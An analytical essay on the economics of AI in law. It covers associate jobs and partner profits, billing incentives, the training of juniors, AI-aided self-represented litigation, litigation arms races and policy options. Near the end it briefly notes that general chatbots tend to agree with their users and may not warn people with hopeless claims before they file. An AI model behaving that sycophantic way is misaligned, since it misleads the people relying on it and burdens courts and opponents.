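Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask how hard it is to separate the task AI can do from the rest of the job. In a weak bundle, the task is easy to separate, so AI takes it over and the job shrinks. In a strong bundle, AI helps with the task, but the worker still sells the whole service and keeps a share of the revenue.

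Garicano's *The task is not the job* (Silicon Continent) gives three reasons why a job's bundle of tasks may hold together, and all three apply to a partner negotiating a merger. The partner cannot predict which routine call will turn into a crisis, understands the contract better after talking to the client, and takes the blame if the deal goes wrong. An associate who checks 500 leases for one type of clause has a much weaker bundle. According to Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy*, Garicano puts a junior lawyer's routine clause drafting among the most exposed kinds of work.

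Gans, in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a strong bundle of tasks in a senior job can preserve that job while eliminating the junior one that used to include the automated task. For example, a partner who knows the client well may find it quicker to have an AI agent draft a document than to brief an associate, and the drafting then becomes part of the partner's job.

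### When AI halves associate time

In a hypothetical firm, 10 partners and 40 associates each work 1,800 hours a year. A typical matter takes 20 partner hours at $1,200 and 80 associate hours at $600, so the client pays $72,000. The firm handles 900 matters a year. Each associate hour costs the firm $300, which leaves $4.32 million per partner before overheads.

AI then cuts the associate time on each matter from 80 hours to 40.

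| | Matters | Partners | Associates | Associates per partner | Profit per partner, hourly | Profit per partner, fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 900 | 10 | 40 | 4 | $4.32 million | $4.32 million |
| Demand fixed | 900 | 10 | 20 | 2 | $3.24 million | $5.40 million |
| Demand doubles | 1,800 | 20 | 40 | 2 | $3.24 million | $5.40 million |
| Demand doubles and partner time also halves | 1,800 | 10 | 40 | 4 | $4.32 million | $10.80 million |

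*Illustrative figures. Rates and the fixed fee of $72,000 stay the same, and the table ignores the cost of the tool.*

If demand is fixed, half the associates' jobs disappear. Partners' profit falls by a quarter under hourly billing and rises by a quarter under fixed fees.

If demand doubles, the associates' jobs come back but leverage does not, because it depends on the ratio of associate to partner hours on each matter. The firm needs ten more partners to handle the extra matters. Some would be today's associates, so promotion is one way for associates to share in the gain. Leverage recovers only if AI saves partners time too. If checking AI drafts instead raises partner time to 25 hours per matter, leverage drops to 1.6.

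Demand is unlikely to double just because matters get cheaper. Under hourly billing, the price of a matter falls by a third, to $48,000. For the number of matters to double, clients would have to buy about 1.7% more for every 1% fall in price. If they bought only 0.5% more, the firm would get 22% more matters and need about 24 associates. A fixed fee earns partners the most but does the least to save associates' jobs, because the price does not fall and clients have no new reason to buy.

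The firm also loses money while it waits. If it bills by the hour and keeps all 40 associates with only half of them busy, profit per partner falls to $2.16 million. It can avoid this without firing anyone, because if a fifth of the associates leave each year and it hires nobody, about 20 will remain after three years. Law graduates who never get an offer then lose the most.

### Pay and hiring so far

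American law firms as a whole do not seem to be shrinking their staff this way. They spent 8.2% more on lawyers' pay in 2025, with increases at every level, according to Thomson Reuters' *Legal Industry Experiencing Tectonic Shift* (2026). Judging by the growth in hours and rates, revenue rose by about 10%, so lawyers' pay grew almost as fast as revenue but more slowly than profit. The 8.2% includes pay for any additional lawyers, so the average lawyer's raise was probably smaller.

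New associates at the top firms have done less well. Their standard starting salary reached $225,000 in late 2023 and had not changed two years later, apart from special bonuses, while associates' average billing rate at the largest firms rose by a third between 2023 and 2026.

Firms' headcount has kept growing, but entry-level hiring can fall even while the total rises. Fortune (2026), citing a document from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, describes a profession whose growth no longer depends on hiring beginners, and legal teams that are adding people who can check AI's output. Wolters Kluwer sells software to lawyers, so its account needs support from hiring records.

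Consulting firms have been more open about hiring fewer juniors. In 2025, Business Insider reported on an internal PwC plan to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by about a third over three years. The plan cited AI, but also work moving offshore and fewer people leaving. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that leading strategy firms had frozen starting salaries for another year. But McKinsey said it would hire more people in North America in 2026.

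The most detailed evidence on young workers covers the whole American economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

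The gap comes from less hiring, not from more people leaving, and base pay has hardly adjusted. One would expect this if many firms let juniors leave without replacing them, as the example firm could. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help them do the work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Critics have offered other explanations, including Google economists who blamed interest rates, according to Fortune. The payroll data allow a rough test, which compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

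| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations, but education explains about half. That may be because the market for graduates weakened for reasons other than AI, or because AI mostly affects the jobs graduates do, and the data cannot show which. The gap also widened at times before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in these payroll records.

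In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including legal work and accounting. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, and only a small part of that gain reached their pay. The study covers the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when the tools could do far less on their own.

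The American age group is a poor match for law firms because most new associates are at least 25 when they finish law school. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, the unadjusted gap is only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. The findings apply better to consulting and audit, where many recruits come straight from college.

### Who pays to train the next experts?

Under hourly billing, clients have paid for much of a junior's training. When a first-year associate spent ten hours on a memo that an experienced lawyer could have written in four, the client often paid for most of the ten. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* compares entry-level hiring to a capital investment, with costs that come first and benefits that build up over years. If AI writes the memo, the client no longer covers that early cost.

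Suppose a firm replaces the lost routine work with 500 hours a year of practice that no client pays for. At $300 an hour, that costs $150,000 a year per junior. The firm gets the money back only if the junior stays, and a rival that trains nobody can afford to offer a higher salary. Each firm would therefore prefer to hire people another firm has trained.

Autor and Thompson note that this cannot work for all firms at once. They expect apprenticeships, clerkships, residencies and simulators to fill the gap eventually, though some of these are unpaid or charge the learner. Young American lawyers, who have already paid for law school, might then have to pay again. The US government covers a large part of the cost of medical residencies, which is another possible model.

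*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models the long-run risk that fewer people learn the trade as machines take over tasks. In the model, experts hire novices for the tasks that machines cannot do, and the novices learn by working with the experts. If machines take over four tasks in ten, each expert hires six novices instead of ten.

The largest firms may be the last to notice a shortage of trained lawyers. If partners stay for 20 years, a firm with 10 partners has to replace one every two years. If it has 40 associates and a fifth leave the post each year, it needs to promote only one in 16 of those leaving. With 20 associates, it needs to promote one in eight, which should still leave plenty of good candidates. Associates who are not promoted often go to smaller firms, government or clients' legal departments. Those employers, including companies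 that hope to use AI to do more legal work in-house, would run short first.

Juniors who do get hired may also learn less. Cline (2026) argues that AI disrupts three ways lawyers learn: drafting, exploratory research and judging how certain to be when the law is unclear. The argument is plausible but needs testing.

### A trial of learning with AI

Four Minnesota law professors, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, ran a first test in late 2025, a randomized trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students (*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, 2026). They expected students who used AI to digest legal materials to understand the materials less well and to do worse once they lost access to the AI.

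Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Who had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo that draws a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Answer six questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

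Students who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better than those of students without AI, and finished them sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They did no worse on the questions. They also did better on the client's problem, where neither group had AI, though the professors had predicted they would do worse.

In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributes the AI users' advantage on the client's problem to a better grasp of the rule. The advantage disappears when the analysis adjusts for the quality of the first memo. But students could consult that memo while they worked on the problem, so those who had used AI might have done better only because they had better notes. Students answered the questions from memory, which makes them a better test of understanding, and on those AI did no harm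 but gave no clear benefit.

When students revised their memos with AI in the last task, weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made their writing less precise. Some of the pattern may also be regression to the mean, which can't be ruled out because no group revised without AI.

The trial lasted about three hours and covered one unfamiliar area of law. The professors also told students to check the AI's answer against the sources, which a busy associate may not do. Schwarcz still sees the loss of skills over years as the biggest risk and doubts employers will prevent it, saying "many law firms don't care about the long-term development of their lawyers".

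The three-month trial with patent lawyers is closer to normal working conditions. Only the senior lawyers did better once they no longer had the assistant, but the trial included too few juniors to rule out a moderate effect on them in either direction.

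## Why the division matters

The fairness of a division is a separate question from its effect on the size of the gain. In the 20-hour matter, AI leaves $1,600 to share after the cost of the tool. If the firm would use the tool however that money is divided, every dollar that goes to the client comes from somebody else. People can reasonably disagree about whether the client who pays for the work deserves the money more than the partners who risked money on the tool or the associates who had to learn to use it.

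How the gain is divided affects its size when the division changes what people do. A firm that expects to lose money by using AI may not use it, and someone who can't afford a lawyer doesn't benefit from the lawyer's AI tools.

### Billing and the decision to adopt AI

At an unchanged $600 an hour, the firm in the example makes $6,000 on the matter without AI and $4,000 with it, counting staff costs only for hours worked. Left to itself, the firm would keep spending 20 hours on the matter, and the $1,600 gain from AI would be lost. With a fixed fee, it makes $7,600 with AI, so it adopts the tool at once.

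Competition narrows the difference. If refusing to use AI gives the hourly firm a chance p of losing the matter to a rival, its average profit without AI is $6,000 × (1 − p). The firm therefore adopts AI, which would leave it with $4,000, only if p exceeds one third, while the fixed-fee firm adopts it even without a risk of losing the matter.

A firm that keeps the whole saving also wastes part of the gain by pricing out some clients. Suppose a second client values the same work at $11,000. The firm could now do it for $4,400, but if it holds its fee at $12,000, the client goes without and $6,600 of possible value is lost. The firm could offer this client a discount, but its other clients might then ask for one too.

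Some evidence links billing method to AI adoption. In Marketplace's *AI use surges in law firms, report says* (2024), Joshua Lenon of the legal software company Clio reports that firms using flat fees were the highest adopters of AI. He also estimates that an hourly lawyer who relies fully on AI could lose up to $27,000 a year in revenue. But flat fees are most common in standardised work such as immigration, which is also easier to automate, so the type of work could explain the link.

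AI adoption may also change how firms bill. In Clio's *2025 Legal Trends Report*, 45% of legal professionals using AI widely had adjusted their pricing because of it: 26% charged more, 11% charged less and 8% had added new fees for AI services. Among partial adopters, 70% had not changed their pricing. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that 86% of solo firms had not changed their pricing, compared with 46% of the largest firms.

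Large firms bill mostly by the hour but have bought AI anyway, which is the main evidence that hourly billing does not strongly discourage firms from buying it. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology used legal AI tools in 2025. Firms chose which questions to answer, so the true share may be a little lower.

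The division of gains may still affect how much lawyers use the AI tools their firms have bought. An operations manager quoted by Clio describes staff who do ten hours of work in ten minutes and then fall behind on their billing targets. One in five wide adopters of AI reported that it made billing targets harder to meet. An associate with a target of 1,800 hours has a personal reason to use the tools sparingly, whatever the partners have decided. The technology chief of one large firm told Bloomberg Law that vetting and training were also holding adoption back.

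Comparing Britain and Ireland with the United States could help show whether hourly billing holds back the use of AI. Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that fixed or flat fees account for 53% of matters in Britain and Ireland, and hourly billing for 32%. If hourly billing does hold AI back, lawyers there should use AI more than American lawyers doing the same kind of work.

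### People priced out of legal help

Many people can't afford a lawyer even with a 30% saving. American legal aid groups that receive federal money through the Legal Services Corporation helped 6.4 million people in 2024 but turned away 49% of the eligible people who asked for help. To qualify in 2026, a family of four can earn at most $41,250.

Low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to LSC's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), based on a survey of about 5,000 adults. Of those who didn't seek help with a problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much chatbots have since helped.

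Faster drafting by lawyers would be of limited help to these people, because drafting is a small part of a small firm's costs. Curl and colleagues cite 2017 data showing that the average lawyer among Clio's customers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. Much of the rest of the day went on finding clients, administration and chasing bills. If AI halved the time spent on those tasks and doubled the paid hours to 3.2, the lawyer could halve the hourly rate and earn the same. By contrast, saving a quarter of the 2.3 billable hours would free only about 35 minutes a day.

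If professional fees don't fall, people who can't afford them gain from AI only through tools they use themselves. The steep rise in self-representation in federal courts suggests that many are using such tools, though perhaps not the poorest. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it. Applied to average quarterly filings, those shares imply that filings with a waiver rose by about 31% and filings without one by about 72%.

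In federal court, the rise in self-representation consists almost entirely of plaintiffs, and the number of cases in which only the defendant is self-represented has fallen slightly (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). Yet defendants have some of the most obvious needs for legal help. In American debt collection cases, which mostly go through state courts, more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond.

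### How self-represented cases end

Easier drafting might lead people to file weaker cases. Shah and Levy looked for this in federal court records, comparing cases that ended within 180 days so that recent and older cases had the same time to finish.

| How self-represented cases ended | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
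| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Dismissals and losses together fell from about 79% to 76%, so there is little sign that the average case got worse. Because the number of cases roughly doubled, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The records do not show what the settlements were worth, and the table leaves out cases that take two years.

Cohen-Sasson looked more directly at AI, using the text of 12,842 complaints in civil rights and other statutory cases. Cohen-Sasson flagged a complaint as probably AI-drafted if it scored high on a combination of even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and a larger share of flagged cases ended before the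 defendant had answered. The win rates were 6.4% for flagged complaints and 8.4% for the others, but these are based on only 47 and 333 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The two studies are more consistent than they seem from their headlines. Flagged complaints made up about 18% of the finished cases that Cohen-Sasson compared. If each was 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, they would raise the overall dismissal rate by only 1.3 points, which is hard to see in national figures.

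AI did not necessarily cause the extra dismissals. People who used it were more often first-time filers, and some may have had claims that no lawyer would take. The flag also wrongly picks out some complaints written before ChatGPT existed. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from effective access, meaning a real chance of surviving the first review and getting a remedy. So far, AI has mainly provided access to drafting. But even before AI, plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Someone who would otherwise have dropped a claim may think a small chance of a settlement is worth the $405 filing fee.

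### The cost to courts and opponents

A dismissed case still takes up other people's time. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the record of every motion, response and order, in 54 of the 94 federal districts. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The number of cases had nearly doubled, and the average case produced 38% more entries, up from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases are not taking longer to finish, so the courts have coped, but they can't add judges unless Congress approves them.

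Employers can also pay more when workers use chatbots to sue without a lawyer. Kristin White, a partner who defends employers, says in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) that such a case costs about 10% to 15% more than a typical employment claim, because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements and file more motions. This is one lawyer's estimate, and defence firms hear most about the cases that go badly. Part of the extra cost is revenue for those firms, so a chatbot that costs a worker almost nothing can lead to more billable hours for the employer's lawyers.

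The worst cases are expensive. In one dispute over internet domain names, the plaintiff repeatedly cited invented cases and filed duplicate motions. The defendants' lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for the time this took. The judge awarded about $66,000, and the plaintiff appealed with a 456-page brief.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden. It cites the higher settlement rate, and says that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement also lead people to sue on their own. Those causes probably matter, but they are unlikely to explain most of the rise in filings. Around the Great Recession, filings by self-represented litigants rose by nearly 13% in six years, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, compared with 86% in the three years to 2025. The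 objection to the word "burden" is fairer, because a court that hears more valid complaints is doing its job, and the figures on docket entries do not separate valid complaints from frivolous ones.

### Why cheaper drafting can make disputes bigger

When both sides have lawyers, AI can increase the amount of work without lowering the bill. Curl and colleagues argue that this is likely because a legal outcome often depends on how good each side's work is relative to the other's.

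A standard model of contests, which the economist Gordon Tullock developed, makes the logic exact. Two sides fight over $100,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the briefs filed. A brief costs $1,000. Each side files more until one more brief adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs, which happens at

briefs per side = amount at stake / (4 × cost of a brief) = 25

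If AI halves the cost of a brief for both sides, each files 50 briefs and spends $25,000, exactly as before.

| Who has AI | Briefs from A | Briefs from B | Each side spends | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 25 | 25 | $25,000 | 50% |
| Only A | 44 | 22 | $22,200 | 67% |
| Both sides | 50 | 50 | $25,000 | 50% |

*Illustrative figures, ignoring the price of the tool.*

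Each side has a good reason to adopt AI, but when both do, neither client is better off and the judge has twice as much to read. The lawyers' revenue does not change. If the judge limits each side to 25 briefs, the clients spend $12,500 each and keep the savings. Page limits, which many courts already impose, can therefore determine whether clients gain. The model is exaggerated because it treats volume as the only thing that matters, and it doesn't apply to work without an opponent, such as writing a will.

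The argument has some historical support. Searchable digital files should have made discovery, the exchange of documents before a trial, much cheaper. But companies also had far more files to search, and each side could ask for more to put pressure on the other. Curl and colleagues cite a survey in which Fortune 200 companies' average costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. They acknowledge that the evidence cannot show that digitisation caused the increase. Contracts have also grown longer. Merger agreements went from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016.

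Early court data are consistent with such an arms race. Shah and Levy report that docket entries per case have risen 23% where both sides have lawyers, though nobody has shown that one side's filings caused the other's, and the number of entries doesn't directly measure cost. AI can also increase the number of disputes. In a rough estimate cited by Curl and colleagues, the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that the volume of litigation will grow two- to fivefold.

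### What official statistics miss

How firms charge also affects whether the gain appears in economic statistics. When firms bill by the hour, the US producer price index may track the hourly rate and miss a fall in the hours a job takes, whereas a law firm that charges a fixed fee can report that fee. Any error in the index also distorts estimated output, because statisticians calculate it by dividing the industry's revenue by the index.

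Suppose the firm in the example cuts the matter from 20 hours to 14 and raises its rate to $743, so the bill falls from $12,000 to $10,400. If the index follows the hourly rate, it records a large price increase.

| After AI | Actual change in the bill | Measured price | Measured output | Measured output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $743 an hour | −13% | +24% | −30% | No change |
| Fixed fee stays at $12,000 | No change | No change | No change | +43% |
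| Fixed fee falls to $10,400 | −13% | −13% | No change | +43% |

*The number of matters stays the same, so true output per hour rises 43% in every row.*

Under hourly billing, the statistics miss the whole productivity gain, so flat productivity figures are weak evidence that AI isn't working. Law firms' price-adjusted revenue from businesses, discussed earlier, was 5.5% above its previous trend in 2025. If hours per matter were falling, this figure understates the true volume of work for the same reason.

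Measured output leaves out work that people do for themselves. Someone who writes a complaint with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $10,000 may be better off, but measured output falls by the lawyer's fee. Statisticians could reduce the error by pricing whole jobs, such as a standard lease review, from law firms' invoices.

### Where the money ends up

A transfer from law partners to large corporate clients mostly moves money between well-off people. Equity partners in the Am Law 100 earn millions of dollars a year, and the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of household-owned shares. A company may pass some of its savings on to customers, particularly if the legal work is part of every sale, as with a mortgage. Savings on a merger are more likely to stay with shareholders because they don't change the company's cost of making another sale.

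A household that hires a lawyer directly has much more to gain. The $3,600 that the client saves under unchanged hourly billing is about 9% of a year's income for a family of four at the legal aid limit, but only 0.1% of the average Am Law 100 partner's profit. If an extra dollar matters more to a poor family than to a rich one, there is reason to care most about divorces, evictions and debts, where the sums are small and clients have the least bargaining power.

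When vendors gain, the money goes to their investors, their staff and the companies that supply their computing power. High vendor profits may pay for better tools, which would increase the total gain later. But profits may also be high only because customers find it hard to switch vendors.

### What each policy would change

Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use is the easiest option, and 79% of the British and Irish public want it, according to Legal Futures. But a client who sees on the bill that the lawyer used AI still doesn't know what the job should cost. An hourly bill already shows the 14 hours. Disclosure would help more if it let clients compare prices for the same job at different firms. Too much disclosure could discourage adoption, since a client who learned everything and bargained the fee down to $10,400 would leave the firm with no gain from the tool. One California lawyer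 quoted by Clio avoids both problems by estimating the time saved and splitting it with the client.

Fixed-fee purchasing does more, because it gives the firm a reason to adopt AI and lets later bidding pass the saving on to buyers. It works best for companies, insurers and governments that buy the same service repeatedly and can tell when a firm has skimped. A public body could use short contracts and publish the winning prices so that smaller buyers can see them too. People who need a lawyer once in ten years would benefit less, unless firms advertised fixed prices.

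For those people, opening the market to new providers could lower prices more directly. Arizona, which lets non-lawyers own law firms, went from 19 authorised firms in 2022 to 136 in 2025, while Utah tightened its rules and its number fell from 39 to 11, according to Curl and colleagues. Utah's regulator had received only twenty complaints, so there was little evidence of harm to consumers, though critics worry about private equity ownership. These counts don't show whether prices fell, and neither state seems to have measured prices. New York may be moving the other way. In March 2026 its legislators were considering a bill to ban AI tools from giving legal advice, which would most hurt people who have no other source of it.

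Competition policy towards AI vendors is mainly a precaution, since rivalry between them currently keeps prices down. The main risks are that firms will be unable to move their procedures to another tool, or that a model developer or database owner will cut off its rivals. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists switching costs and interoperability among European regulators' concerns about AI in general. Rules that let firms export their data and procedures would keep switching easy, but clients would benefit only if competition between law firms then made them pass on the savings.

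Public legal tools reach people whom none of the other measures would help. New Yorkers can answer a debt collection lawsuit with a form, but they have to decide whether to invoke "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain such questions and sued to protect them from the rules against practising law without a licence. It won at first, but a federal appeals court overturned the decision. A court or legal aid group could offer an AI tool that explains these questions if the state explicitly allowed it. Such a tool could also warn people with hopeless claims before they file, which a general chatbot that tends to agree with its user may not do.

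With better tools, more people would go to court, so courts would need more capacity to hear cases. Shah and Levy suggest letting federal judges use AI more freely or sending simple cases to magistrate judges. Adding judges would be expensive. Curl and colleagues cite Arbel's estimate that even spending all $2.7 billion of American civil legal aid money on the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. That would also leave no money for the people legal aid now serves.
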